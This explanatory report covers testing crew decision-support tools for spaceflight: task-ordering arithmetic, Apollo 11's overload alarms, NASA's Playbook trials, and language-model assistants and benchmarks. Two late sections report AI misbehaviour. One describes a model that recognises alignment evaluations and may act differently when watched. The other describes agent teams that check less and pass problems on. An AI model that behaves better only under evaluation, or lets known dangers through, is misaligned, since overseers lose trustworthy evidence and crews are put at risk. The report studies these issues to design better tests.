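Often the crew won't know which deadline is right. Let *q* be the chance that it is the earlier one. The expected loss is 300*q* with A first and 100 with B first, so B should go first when *q* exceeds one third. In general, the threshold is A's loss divided by B's, so errors in the risk scores matter again. If B's true loss is 1,500, the threshold falls to one fifteenth, and if it is 60, A should go first whatever *q* is.

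A wrong estimate of a task's length does the same damage as a wrong deadline. If B takes 80 minutes instead of 60, doing A first means B ends at minute 95, too late even for the original deadline. B could easily take that long on a distant ship, where no controller is reading out the steps.

### Dependencies, skills and equipment

With a second astronaut, the crew could do A and B at the same time. That would remove the conflict unless only one astronaut had trained for the repairs or both repairs needed the same meter.

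Dependencies can make a harmless-looking task urgent. Suppose nobody can start B until someone has spent ten minutes restoring power to a workbench. The power failure has a risk score close to zero, so a ranking by risk puts the repair last. But B takes 60 minutes and must be finished by minute 90, so the power has to be back by minute 30. The right order is A, then the repair, then B, which ends at minute 85. If the astronaut does the repair first, A ends at minute 25 and the crew loses 100.

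Professional planners spend weeks working such things out for the ISS. *The path to crew autonomy* adds that these experts keep in mind the station's physical layout and the crew's abilities and preferences. Much of this knowledge may not be in any database, so a builder has to find out what the tool lacks and let the crew supply it.

### What the tool should report and when it should re-rank

The tool should report the chance of each deadline that would change the order, as well as a best estimate of the time to effect. If it reports only that B must probably be finished by minute 90, the crew can't see the 40 per cent chance of an earlier deadline, which would be a reason to start with B. The tool should also give the length of each task, its latest safe start and the loss if it is late, and name the assumption that decides the order. For the two repairs, it might report: "Do A first, because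 B can probably wait until minute 90. Start with B if the chance of a minute-70 deadline rises above one third."

The probabilities don't have to be very accurate to help. If the true chance of the earlier deadline is 60 per cent and the tool estimates 40, it still picks the right order. *Robust Operations Management on Mars* (Saint-Guillain, 2019) tested this on real planning problems from a two-week simulated Mars mission in Utah. Schedules that allowed for uncertainty significantly outperformed those built on fixed values, even when the probabilities used were very poor estimates.

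NASA has also built a program, Crosscheck, that explains the behaviour of the Perseverance rover's automated scheduling system to its users on the ground (*Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*, 2020). A crew would need similar but much shorter explanations, since it might have only minutes to read them.

Sometimes the best first task is to gather information, which a tool that ranks only repairs would never suggest. A must start by minute 5, so the astronaut has five minutes to spare. Suppose a pressure reading taken in that time would show whether B's deadline is minute 70 or minute 90. If it is minute 90, the astronaut does A, which ends exactly at minute 20, and then B, which ends at minute 80. If it is minute 70, the astronaut does B at once and finishes at minute 65. When *q* is one third, the reading cuts the expected loss from 100 to 33.

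The tool also has to re-rank tasks when the facts change, and account for the work already done. Suppose the astronaut starts A at once, and at minute 8 a new reading shows that B's deadline is minute 70. Dropping A and starting B saves B with two minutes to spare. If the reading instead arrives at minute 12, B can't end before minute 72, so the astronaut should finish A. A tool that moved B to the top at minute 12 would lose both tasks.

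Reasons to re-rank the tasks include new readings, a new fault, a repair that overruns, a missing part, or a crew member who falls ill or decides to do something else. For each of these, the builder can work out how soon the new order must appear. In this example, switching to B helps only until minute 10, so a tool that updates every 15 minutes would be too slow.

### Apollo 11's overloaded computer

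During the first Moon landing, in July 1969, the lander's guidance computer had more work than it could do and dropped some of it. The computer could run only one job at a time. A program called the Executive chose among the waiting jobs by a priority number that programmers had given each one. Every unfinished job also took up memory, and there was room for eight.

SERVICER, the job that navigated and steered the lander, started afresh every two seconds. During the descent, meaningless signals from the rendezvous radar's electronics took up so much of the computer's time that some runs of SERVICER were unfinished when the next one began. *Exegesis of the 1201 and 1202 Alarms* (1969), a letter to NASA from George Cherry, who directed the MIT Instrumentation Laboratory's work on the lander's software, gives the arithmetic. Two counters each interrupted the computer 6,400 times a second, and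 each interruption took 11.72 microseconds, so the computer lost 15 per cent of its time. The programmers had made sure that the software could tolerate a loss of about 10 per cent.

Unfinished jobs filled the computer's memory five times in less than five minutes. Each time, the computer showed alarm 1201 or 1202, stopped all its jobs and restarted only those on lists the programmers had provided. This cleared the backlog but also removed some displays the astronauts had asked for, though the astronauts could call them back.

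The designers had rejected the method of dropping the lowest-priority jobs, although people often say this is what the computer did. Cherry explained that a low-priority job might still be crucial. SERVICER, the program steering the lander, had a priority of 20, compared with 30 for reading the astronauts' keystrokes and 32 for reading the landing radar, which took only a millisecond or so at a time. If the Executive had dropped jobs by priority, it could have stopped SERVICER. The computer used priority numbers to choose which job ran next, and restart lists to identify the jobs the landing could not do without. A tool for a crew also needs to separate order from importance, because a two-minute task can deserve to go first without being important.

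The programmers had drawn up those lists long before the flight. Cherry described the restarted jobs as the ones required "in the programmer's limited fallible viewpoint" and warned that a programmer might forget a crucial one. Even the displays weren't always dispensable. Eyles (2004), one of the MIT programmers, explains in *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer* that Buzz Aldrin had called up a comparison of the radar's altitude with the computer's. It was there to help the crew and Houston decide whether to let the computer use the radar data. The comparison vanished at the first alarm, and the second alarm came when Aldrin called it up again.

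People still had to decide whether to land. Smithsonian Magazine's *Troubleshooting 101 (1201 actually, and 1202 too)* describes a rehearsal on 5 July in which a supervisor deliberately triggered a 1201 alarm. The guidance officer, Steve Bales, could not work out what it meant and wrongly aborted the simulated landing. The team spent four hours the next day training on such alarms. According to Eyles, a review before the real landing had found that it was safe to continue after a 1202 alarm unless the alarm came too often or the lander left its path. Houston still took half a minute to answer the first 1202 alarm. Neil Armstrong later said the alarms had kept the crew's attention inside the cockpit when they would normally have been studying the landing site.

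Ranking a crew's repairs is harder than ranking the Apollo computer's jobs. The programmers had written all of the computer's few jobs and knew what each one did and roughly how long it took. Dropping a run of SERVICER did little harm because a new one was about to start. Nobody has planned the repair for an unforeseen fault, its length is a guess, and a crew that skips it may not get another chance. Apollo's method also dealt only with temporary overloads. Cherry called a permanent overload very dangerous, and that is what a crew faces when a damaged ship needs more repairs than the crew has time to make.

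Engineers could still copy part of the method by listing, before the flight, tasks that no ranking may remove, such as checking the cabin air after a fire. The list would not help with new faults, but testers could check it separately from the rest of the tool.

The source of the overload also shows what testing can miss. The crew's checklist told them to put the radar switch in the position that caused the problem. Some engineers knew how the radar electronics behaved, and others knew what a 15 per cent loss would do to the landing software, but the two groups had never discussed it.

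### NASA's laboratory studies of Playbook

Astronauts on the ISS can't rearrange their own schedules. NASA's Ames Research Center has developed a program called Playbook that would let them. It shows a row for each crew member, and users drag activities into place. If an activity breaks a constraint, Playbook marks it in red.

Playbook checks constraints but does not assess importance. A planner in Mission Control enters the constraints. In the laboratory, the experimenters also gave each activity a high, medium or low priority. With the two repairs above, and B's deadline at minute 70, Playbook would mark one task late whichever order the astronaut chose. It would not show that one choice is three times as bad as the other. If nobody had entered the deadlines, it would show no problem.

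The experiments therefore measure how well people fit tasks into a day after someone else has set the priorities. In *Towards a Characterization of Scheduling Task Complexity*, Karasinski, Bresina and colleagues (2022) report on 31 participants, most of whom had little planning experience. About half filled a mostly empty day with 24 activities. The rest had to fit new high-priority activities into a full day. In each trial, a third or two thirds of the activities had a constraint, and all the constraints were of one kind: a time of day, a resource such as a radio link, a shared piece of equipment, or an order relative to another activity.

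More constraints generally made scheduling harder. Marquez, Edwards and colleagues (2021), in *Human Performance of Novice Schedulers for Complex Spaceflight Operations Timelines*, found effects on efficiency, accuracy and workload among the 15 people who filled the empty day. The kind of constraint also mattered. Marquez and Karasinski, in *Crew Autonomy through Self-Scheduling*, report that time-of-day limits took participants much longer to resolve, while shared equipment led to more violations. A crew would also face time limits and shared equipment when two urgent repairs need the same tools.

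Karasinski and Bresina's team scored the finished plans by what people had left out:

score = 100 × (*U*_H/*T*_H) + 10 × (*U*_M/*T*_M) + (*U*_L/*T*_L)

Here *U* is the number of activities left out, *T* is the total number, and H, M and L stand for high, medium and low priority. Lower scores are better. The published scores fit eight activities at each level, so leaving out one activity adds 12.5 if it is high priority, 1.25 if medium and 0.125 if low. A plan that omits all the medium and low activities scores 11, which is better than the 12.5 for a plan that omits a single high one.

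People did well on this measure, scheduling every high- and medium-priority activity in 226 of 248 trials. But the score doesn't depend on when an activity happens, so a plan that puts an urgent repair in the evening can score as well as one that puts it first. It would also be a poor measure for a risk-scoring tool, because several moderate losses can together be worse than one large one.

The researchers also tried to predict which problems people would find hard by having a program build thousands of random schedules. The predictions were fairly good for filling an empty day but poor for changing a full one, which is closer to what a crew does after an anomaly. When two thirds of the activities in a full day had time-of-day limits, people found the problem the second hardest of nine, but the program rated it the easiest. Testers should therefore check that people find a problem hard before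 using it as a hard case for a crew.

The experimenters told participants to place high-priority activities first, then medium, then low, but participants did not always do so. *Exploring Self-Scheduling Strategies and Heuristics in Novice Schedulers* (Karasinski, Shyr and colleagues, 2023) reports that adherence in the group that filled an empty day fell from about 75 per cent to about 50 per cent over the trials. Many had learned to place the activities with constraints before the easier ones. This is often sensible, since an activity that fits in only one slot should get that slot. In a smaller study of nine people, though, many were slow to notice that their strategy had stopped working.

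Marquez, Sullivan and Karasinski, in *The Role of Trust and Usability in Enabling Spaceflight Crew Autonomy*, report an average trust score of 5.94 out of 7 for the program, Playbook, with higher trust among people who found it easier to use. Playbook behaved reliably throughout, so the result doesn't show whether those people would have noticed a mistake. Trust that follows ease of use could be a problem if a tool is easy to use but makes mistakes.

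### Playbook in simulated missions

One astronaut has used Playbook on the ISS to plan an afternoon. Zheng (2023) writes that this was achievable, but that the program's features at the time could not handle the station's complex constraints. Most of the other evidence comes from HERA, a habitat at NASA's Johnson Space Center where crews of four live in isolation for 45 days.

In HERA's Campaign 6, each of the 16 crew members had to plan one day for the whole crew. *Promoting Crew Autonomy in a Human Spaceflight Earth Analog Mission through Self-Scheduling* (Marquez, Shelat and Karasinski, 2022) describes the two aids being tested. "No-Go Zones" shade the times when an activity would break a constraint, and "Suggested Fixes" propose changes that would remove a violation. The first two crews worked without the aids and the last two had them.

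*Validation of Self-Scheduling Countermeasures in NASA's HERA Campaign 6* (Karasinski, Shelat and Marquez, 2025) reports that crew members took 20 per cent less time and committed 33 per cent fewer violations with the aids, but neither difference was statistically significant. Preliminary results in earlier slides, *Crew Autonomy through Self-Scheduling* (Marquez, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), showed smaller differences. The median time fell from 47.8 to 43.7 minutes, the median number of violations fell from 71 to 58, and workload hardly changed.

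The aids may still be useful despite the lack of a significant difference. With eight people in each group, a difference would have to be about 1.5 standard deviations for a standard test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The evidence may be weaker than a sample of 16 suggests, because crew members planned together although the researchers had asked them to work alone. This makes the study closer to a comparison of two crews with two others. The days they planned also varied greatly in difficulty.

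Campaign 7 had a better design. Each of its 16 crew members planned two days, and this time the first two crews had the aids and the last two did not. Reversing the order makes it easier to separate the effect of the aids from any drift between early and late missions. The campaign's paper, *Analog Astronaut Self-Scheduling in NASA's HERA Campaign 7* (2025), focuses mainly on the No-Go Zones.

Shelat, Homer and colleagues, in *Multidimensional Usability Assessment in Spaceflight Analog Missions*, combined the ratings that all 32 crew members gave Playbook. Usability averaged 88 out of 100 with the aids and 82 without, a difference that was not significant. NASA's handbook sets a benchmark of about 85 for a usable system. Two of six narrower ratings improved significantly with the aids, efficiency (*p* = 0.033) and dependability (*p* = 0.018). But neither result passes a strict correction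 for the seven comparisons the researchers made, which requires a *p* below about 0.007. The ratings suggest that crews prefer to have the aids, but they don't measure whether the plans were better.

*Crew Autonomy through Self-Scheduling* (Marquez, 2025) reports that crews in HERA Campaign 6 moved about one in four of the activities they were allowed to move. About half of the changes in start time were 30 minutes or less, and a sixth were five minutes or less. Crews often made these changes to match the schedule to what they were actually doing. A tool that re-ranks repairs could use these updates, since task A has only five minutes of slack.

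None of this planning was urgent. Crews had 75 minutes to plan their work for a day at least two days away, and a planner in Mission Control checked the result. The studies provide good evidence that astronauts can handle a complicated schedule, but they provide very little evidence about whether a tool can decide within ten minutes which of two failing systems to deal with first.

### Measures for a test

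Since Playbook's measures don't cover the choice of what to save, a builder needs others. The following would test the order itself, before anyone studies whether a crew would accept wrong advice:

- **Missed deadlines.** Count the tasks that end after their time to effect, and note which of them no order could have saved.
- **Loss against the best order.** Subtract the loss under the best possible order from the loss under the tool's order.
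- **Stability.** Change each input by a small, realistic amount and record how often the first task changes, and what the change costs.
- **Speed of re-ranking.** Measure the time from a new reading to a new order, and compare it with the last moment at which the new order would help.

Counting missed deadlines alone can favour the wrong tool. Suppose testers run the two repairs 100 times, and B has the earlier deadline in half of the runs:

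| Order | Missed deadlines | Total loss | Loss above the best order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first every time | 50 | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| B first every time | 100 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Best order in each run, with hindsight | 50 | 5,000 | 0 |

Putting B first misses twice as many deadlines but loses a third less. The comparison with hindsight is harsh, however, if the tool has no way of finding out B's deadline. In that case, 10,000 is the best it can do, and the remaining 5,000 is due to not knowing the deadline. Testers should report the comparison with hindsight, to show how much a better sensor could reduce the loss, and the comparison with the best result possible on the available information, to show whether the tool used that information well.

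For one astronaut and a few tasks, a computer can find the best order by trying every one. Eight tasks have 40,320 orders, and ten have about 3.6 million. Random ordering and sorting by deadline are useful lower benchmarks. The crew doesn't need a tool that can't beat sorting by deadline, which takes one line of code.

People have to assign the losses used in the test, and experts may disagree about them. Two panels could assign the values separately, before they see the tool's answers. The disagreement doesn't matter if the tool's order does well with both sets of values. If it does well with only one, the order in effect reflects that panel's view of what the mission should sacrifice, and the mission's managers should settle that question before launch.

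Stability should be judged carefully, because some changes of order are right. When the chance of B's earlier deadline rises from 32 to 35 per cent, the best order changes, but the wrong choice adds only about 5 units of expected loss. The tool should show that the two orders are nearly tied and let the astronaut carry on. If swapping tools and procedures takes three minutes, going from A to B and back takes six, one more than A can wait. The crew could then lose A even though every list it saw was close to the best. A sensible rule is to change the order only when doing so is expected to prevent more loss than the switch causes.

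A tool could also pass a stability test by never changing the order of tasks. The test should therefore mix small changes that ought to make no difference with ones that call for a new order, such as the reading at minute 8 that makes it right to abandon A. Testers should also run identical inputs several times, particularly if a language model does the planning, since its order may vary between runs.

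The test cases should include days on which every task fits and days on which some tasks must be left out. Both should combine several kinds of constraint, which the laboratory studies of Playbook did not do. As with the risk scores, a separate team should write some of the cases, using repairs that the builder has never seen. For those cases, testers should check whether the tool reports that the repair time is unknown, because an invented task length can spoil the order as badly as a wrong risk score.

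## Testing tools built on language models

The tests for risk scores and task orders are designed for tools that return a number or a list. NASA's Holy Grail agent and the ammonia triage prototype instead use a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece. Developers often connect such a model to documents, simulators and other AI agents, and each connection can introduce errors.

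### What changes in a test

An astronaut who asks a language model about a scrubber fault might get the answer "You probably have an hour or so, but check the fan first." This is hard to score because it is unclear whether a true time to effect of 50 minutes would make the answer wrong, or whether the hour includes checking the fan. One remedy is to make the model fill in fixed fields, such as the time to effect and the first task, which a program can compare with the correct values. Testers should also check that any accompanying sentences agree with the fields, since a hurried astronaut may read only one of them.

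A language model can also invent details, such as a valve number that doesn't exist on the ship. Giving it the relevant documents helps, but the software may fetch the wrong document, or the model may cite a real page that doesn't support its claim. Testers have to read each cited page to check that it supports the claim.

A tool built on a language model can give different answers to the same question because it usually picks each word partly at random from the likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

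The model may also change. A supplier that runs a model on its own servers can replace it without changing its name. Keeping a copy on board prevents that, but engineers can still alter the model's behaviour by editing its instructions, adding documents or compressing it to save memory. An average score may not reveal the change. Suppose the old and new versions each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, but the new one gets ten questions wrong that the old one got right. If one of those ten is about ammonia, the crew may be worse off. Testers should rerun every old case after each change and list the answers that got worse.

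### Questions from the space station

In July 2025 an astronaut on the ISS commanded four robots in a mock Martian landscape in Germany and typed questions to an assistant called NealAI. A small language model, running on the ground beside the robots, sorted each question into one of five categories, then received the information for that category and wrote an answer (Knestel, Mayershofer and colleagues, *NealAI*, 2025).

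In separate ground tests, a member of the team judged 76 per cent of 387 answers correct. The figure was 86 per cent when the model had chosen the right category and 43 per cent when it had not. These figures imply that somewhat more than half of the wrong answers came after the model chose the wrong category, so testing the language model alone would have missed a large part of the problem.

Giving the model more information did not always improve its sorting. When the researchers removed details of the robots' current state from the sorting step, the model sorted 90 per cent of questions about manual control correctly, up from 71 per cent. But for questions about specific robot actions, the figure fell from 74 to 48 per cent.

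The assistant answered the astronaut's questions inconsistently. It wrongly named Bert, a small four-legged robot, as the fastest of the four robots, but when he asked for Bert's speed, it correctly replied that it did not have that information. One correct refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will decline the next question it can't answer.

### EVA-Bench and other spacewalk tests

BXS-Lab's *EVA-Bench* is a larger test that covers spacewalks, which NASA calls extravehicular activities or EVAs. It contains 651 tasks based on 84 NASA documents. Of these, 516 are single questions and 135 are simulated missions, in which the model has to use tools, follow procedures in order and respond to planted faults. BXS-Lab tested nine models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on it, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1.

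UC Davis' *AI-Enabled Decision Support for EVA Operations* reports that the models did well at retrieving procedures but significantly worse at multi-step planning and contingencies, though it gives no figures. Some decline is to be expected because errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would complete a 13-step procedure without a mistake only 51 per cent of the time. A crew needs the most help with contingencies, since it can look up a routine procedure itself.

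EVA-Bench multiplies each score by a penalty for unsafe behaviour. A critical violation reduces the score to zero, a major one to 30 per cent of its value and a minor one to 90 per cent. This is better than ignoring safety, but an average can still hide a dangerous model. A model that performs perfectly in 90 missions out of 100 and commits a critical violation in the other ten averages 0.90. It ranks above a model that scores 0.85 every time with no violations, even though the first model could kill someone in one mission out of ten. Testers should therefore report critical violations separately.

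The benchmark calls for some caution because its reference answers are public, so later models may have seen them in training. In addition, the default judge for some comparisons is Claude Opus 4.6, one of the nine models under test. The laboratory hides the models' names from the judge, but the judge might still favour answers in its own style.

Gallardo, Doudatcz and colleagues (2026), in *Context Aware AI Assistant and AR Interface for Lunar Extravehicular Activity*, do give figures, for an assistant that shows instructions inside a spacewalker's helmet. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, the procedures, the telemetry and a list of faults with their remedies. They then scored it on 111 synthetic scenarios:

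| Scenario | Number | Correct action (out of 3) | Order of problems (out of 2) | Total (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | 12 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| One fault | 38 | 1.97 | 2.00 | 8.15 |
| Several faults | 30 | 1.83 | 1.90 | 7.73 |
| Readings near a limit | 20 | 1.35 | 1.95 | 5.24 |
| Lunar vehicle faults | 11 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 3.96 |

The totals also include marks for detecting the fault and judging its urgency. When there were several faults, the model nearly always ordered them correctly but often prescribed the wrong action. A test of the task order alone would have made it look almost ready. The published parts don't quite add up to the totals (for several faults they come to 8.46), so small differences between the rows deserve little weight.

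When a pressure was near a limit, the model sometimes rounded it or confused the order of the thresholds. One of the vehicle faults required a 13-step restart that depended on exact switch positions and timings. Conventional code would handle both the threshold checks and the restart sequence more reliably.

### RASAGE and the reconstruction of Apollo 14

The UC Davis researchers also built RASAGE, a system meant to do some of Mission Control's work during a spacewalk. Li and Whittle's *Toward an Earth-Independent System for EVA Mission Planning* describes a prototype based on Phi-4-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. One agent plans the work, a second searches NASA documents and runs simulations, a third checks the results against safety limits, and a fourth writes the advice. The simulations include a route planner and a model of how much energy a walk takes.

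The team tested the system by reconstructing the spacewalks of Apollo 14. In 1971, two astronauts on that mission tried to reach the rim of Cone Crater with only a paper map, but they became disoriented and tired, and turned back about 40 metres short. UC Davis says the reconstruction shows that several agents can replicate key functions of Mission Control and trace their advice to source documents, but gives no success rate.

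A reconstruction shows that the parts work together on a realistic case, but it is weak evidence of good judgement because everyone now knows where the crater was. Li and Whittle also planned to train their model on transcripts of the Apollo missions, and a model trained on them might reproduce what happened instead of working out what to do. Testers could reduce this problem by releasing each fact only when the crew or Houston learned it, and by changing the case so that the right advice is no longer in the transcripts. For example, they could move the crater or make a suit use oxygen faster.

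Li and Whittle plan stronger tests. They want to compare RASAGE's routes with the shortest routes and with experts' plans, and they aim to save more than 20 per cent of the energy while almost never breaking a safety limit. They also plan trials in which people handle simulated faults under a communication delay, with and without the system.

### Why a stable answer can be wrong

*A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (De Curtò, Schneider and colleagues, March 2026) reports an experiment that measured how much a model's decisions vary between runs. The researchers wrote ten fault scenarios for uncrewed systems, such as a Mars navigation satellite and a buoy on Saturn's moon Titan, and gave them to three models that anyone can download: Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3. For each scenario, each model chose from a fixed set of options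 three times at a temperature of 0.05 and three times at 0.30, giving 180 answers in total.

The researchers defined stability as the share of answers that agreed with the majority for the same model, scenario and temperature. It fell from 0.989 at a temperature of 0.05, where one of 90 answers differed from its majority, to 0.956 at 0.30, where four of 90 did.

The models gave stable answers, but many were wrong. At the lower temperature, the majority answer was right in eight scenarios for Llama, six for Qwen3 and five for DeepSeek, which left 11 of the 30 majority answers wrong. Only one of the 90 individual answers differed from the majority, so at least ten of those 11 wrong answers were unanimous.

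Asking a model the same question repeatedly exposes errors that come from random sampling, but it can't correct a false assumption or supply a missing fact. In one scenario, a swarm of tiny spacecraft near Jupiter had a drifting clock. Correcting it would have taken eight minutes and sacrificed more science than the drift did, so the right choice was to leave it alone. Llama and Qwen3 both chose to correct it, with 92 per cent confidence. De Curtò and colleagues recommend a majority vote, but a vote among the three models would have given the wrong answer here.

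The models' stated confidence didn't help to identify their errors. It averaged 84 per cent when they were right and 82 per cent when they were wrong. A display that turned amber when confidence fell below 80 per cent would have given the crew little warning of errors.

The accuracy figures are uncertain, because eight right answers out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent. A rule of always taking the most cautious option scored zero. Scenarios in which that option is never right may suit robots doing science, but they would be a strange test for a tool that protects a crew. The models took about two seconds to answer on average, but they ran on a commercial internet service, so the test doesn't show how fast they would run on a spacecraft's computer.

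### NASA's offline medical assistant

NASA's Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant is meant to help the astronaut responsible for medical care when doctors on Earth cannot answer in time. To test it, NASA used a type of examination taken by medical students, in which examiners follow a simulated consultation and award marks from a checklist covering the patient's history, the physical examination, reasoning, treatment and communication.

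*Objective Structured Clinical Evaluation*, a set of slides by Nelson and colleagues from February 2025, reports scores of 75 per cent for a version of the assistant using Google's Gemma 2 and 78.5 per cent for one using Meta's Llama 3.1. The hardware was too small for the larger versions of Llama, so the team tested the one with 8 billion parameters. In June 2025 Nelson and colleagues reported results for the assistant with Llama 3.1 on three cases, scored by three physicians, one of them also an astronaut. It scored 74 per cent for pain in the side, 80 per cent for ear pain and 88 per cent for an ankle injury.

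These percentages are shares of the available marks, so a score of 80 per cent could mean small omissions throughout, or an excellent interview followed by the wrong drug. The second possibility matters because the *Objective Structured Clinical Evaluation* abstract reports lower marks for treatment than for diagnosis, and occasional trouble with complex cases. The slides also give no score for an astronaut working without the assistant, so they can't show whether it would help.

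The physicians' scores were highly correlated, at 0.74 to nearly 1. But correlation doesn't measure differences in strictness. If one physician scored every case 20 points lower than another did, their scores would still correlate perfectly.

Since then the team has moved the assistant from remote servers to a computer that works offline. *Doc-in-a Box* (Garcia, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes replacing a 70-billion-parameter model with a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. It lists among its lessons that modest-sized models give accurate answers without invented facts. Testers should check that claim, because NealAI used a Mistral model of the same size and did invent answers.

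Red Hat, whose software runs the models, reports that NASA is testing the assistant on the ground-based twin of a computer aboard the ISS. Red Hat's software packages each model in a container, a sealed bundle that engineers can reproduce exactly, which makes it easier to prevent unnoticed changes. *NASA tests offline medical AI assistant for astronauts* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the assistant was still in testing in June 2026. The assistant can now also use images, and *NASA Human Research Program's Continue Using of AI Technology* (Le, 2026) describes connecting it to a portable ultrasound scanner in a simulated mission. Garcia and colleagues report 77 to 88 per cent accuracy, measured against a physician, in the same type of examination, but they don't specify which model achieved it. The scores for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 can't replace a test of the version that would fly.

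### Microsoft's diagnostic system

The spaceflight tests used models well behind the strongest ones of late 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A medical study published in *Science* on 22 October 2026 shows how much a stronger model and a better design can achieve, although its system, Microsoft's MAI-DxO, also ran on an older model, GPT-5. MAI-DxO starts with a patient's complaint, asks questions, orders tests and revises its list of possible diagnoses, while several AI agents challenge each other's conclusions.

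IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that Microsoft's system was right on 83 per cent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians with reference materials were right on 36 per cent. Physicians without references were right on 22 per cent, according to *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026). On 325 emergency cases that were more ordinary, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent.

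The advantage is large enough to make "AI can't handle hard cases" a poor reason to reject a medical tool. But the study measured diagnosis in written simulations. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* explains that the software could generate an answer when a patient's file lacked one, and that the study did not test whether the treatment was safe. Clinicians who reviewed 71 of the emergency cases corrected 13 of the reference diagnoses, so anyone writing test cases for a spacecraft should expect errors in their own answer key as well.

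### What carries over to a spacecraft's computer

MAI-DxO's score doesn't carry over to a spacecraft because GPT-5 runs in data centres. A model's parameters have to fit in the computer's memory. At 16 bits each, 24 billion parameters need 48 gigabytes, or 12 if compressed to 4 bits each. A trillion parameters would need 500 gigabytes even after that compression. The Nvidia A100 processor that Garcia and colleagues added to their portable computer has at most 80. The spaceflight tests of small models may therefore be closer to what a crew would get than the results of the best models, though small models have also been improving. Testers should examine the compressed model on the flight computer, since compression can change its answers.

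The design is easier to reuse. A small model can also ask one question at a time and choose the next test by weighing what each would use up, including crew time and irreplaceable supplies. Testers could rerun Microsoft's cases and allow only the examinations available on the ship. The tool then couldn't make a diagnosis that depends on an MRI scan, and would have to recommend a treatment that is reasonable for several possible illnesses.

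Before launch, builders could also use the strongest models to write difficult test cases or look for mistakes in the smaller model's answers, with specialists checking the results.

### Models that recognise a test

Testing a model shows how it will behave in flight only if it behaves the same way in the test as it does in flight. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a problem with this assumption in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In one of its tests, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

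The finding makes good behaviour in the test harder to interpret, because the model might be more careful when it reasons that someone is checking. It doesn't show that the model would behave worse outside a test. Suppose testers run 300 trials and the model mentions a possible test in 96 per cent of them. That leaves 12 trials in which it doesn't, and 12 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 22 per cent. The model may have suspected a test in those 12 as well, since it can take something into account without writing it down.

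The opposite mistake could be just as dangerous on a spacecraft. After processing hundreds of simulated ammonia leaks, a tool might treat a real one as another exercise and recommend an action it would otherwise rate as too risky.

It is unclear how far this applies to the small models that would fit on a spacecraft. Testers can check by running the same fault twice, once with obvious signs of a test, such as round numbers and invented names, and once in the format of live telemetry, with ordinary noise and routine questions around it. If the advice differs, only the realistic version is useful evidence of how the model would behave in flight. Matching advice is reassuring, but the model may still have recognised both as tests.

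### Teams of agents that check less

RASAGE and MAI-DxO both divide the work among several agents, partly so that one can catch another's mistakes, but this can fail. In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan and colleagues studied software and consulting tasks in which teams of agents acted less safely than a single agent. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, meaning that agents in a team checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on.

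Adding a second agent can reduce the share of dangerous errors caught, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose one agent working alone catches 90 per cent of them. Two agents that each check as carefully as the first, and independently, would together catch 99 per cent. But if each checks only half as often because the other is there, each catches 45 per cent, and together they catch about 70 per cent (1 − 0.55 × 0.55).

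In Srinivasan and colleagues' study, naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification. Group discussion and mutual criticism among the agents did not reliably help. MAI-DxO's high score shows that a team of agents can still perform well, but it measures diagnostic accuracy, not how often the team lets a known danger through.

To test whether a multi-agent system like RASAGE catches its own errors, testers could make the document-searching agent return an outdated oxygen limit and count how often the error reaches the astronaut. They should run the same cases with a single agent, because a team of agents that catches fewer planted errors than a single agent isn't worth the extra computing.

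### A test procedure

Before the first run, testers should freeze the whole system: the model, its compression, the sampling temperature, the instructions, the documents and the simulators. Testers need to repeat the tests if any of these changes later.

Testers should run each case repeatedly. Three runs, as in the March 2026 experiment, are too few to find rare errors. If a tool gives a dangerous answer in 1 run out of 20, three runs have only a 14 per cent chance of showing it, while 59 runs have a 95 per cent chance. Testers can reserve 59 runs for the cases where a wrong answer could kill someone. They should report the worst answer as well as the most common one, because a crew in flight will get the answer from only one run.

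Testers should reword the input to check that the tool gives the same advice when the facts are the same. An engineer might write "reduced flow in scrubber 2" where a tired astronaut says "the second scrubber sounds wrong". Listing two repairs in the opposite order shouldn't change their ranking. Some versions should include a wrong guess, such as "I think it's just the sensor", to test whether the tool simply agrees. Testers should also reword the builder's instructions to the model, since Nelson and colleagues' lessons from the medical assistant include "Prompt is EVERYthing".

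If a tool cites a pressure reading as its main reason, testers can delete the reading and run the case again. If the answer and its confidence don't change, that suggests the stated reason wasn't the real one. Testers can also make two gauges disagree. A good answer would point out the conflict and suggest a measurement to settle it. The false ammonia alarm of 2015 would make a good test case.

Tests should include faults that have no procedure. For a pump fault, for example, testers can delete the right procedure from the documents and leave a similar one for a different pump. The tool should report that it has found no procedure for this pump. Presenting the other pump's steps as the approved ones should count as a serious failure, even if the steps happen to work.

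**Give credit for declining.** If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a tool that always guesses will come out ahead. Suppose testers instead give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −9 for a wrong answer. Answering then pays only when the chance of being right is above 90 per cent. Here are three tools on the same 100 questions:

| Tool | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score |
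|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 80 | 20 | 0 | −100 |
| Declines when unsure | 57 | 3 | 40 | 30 |
| Always declines | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

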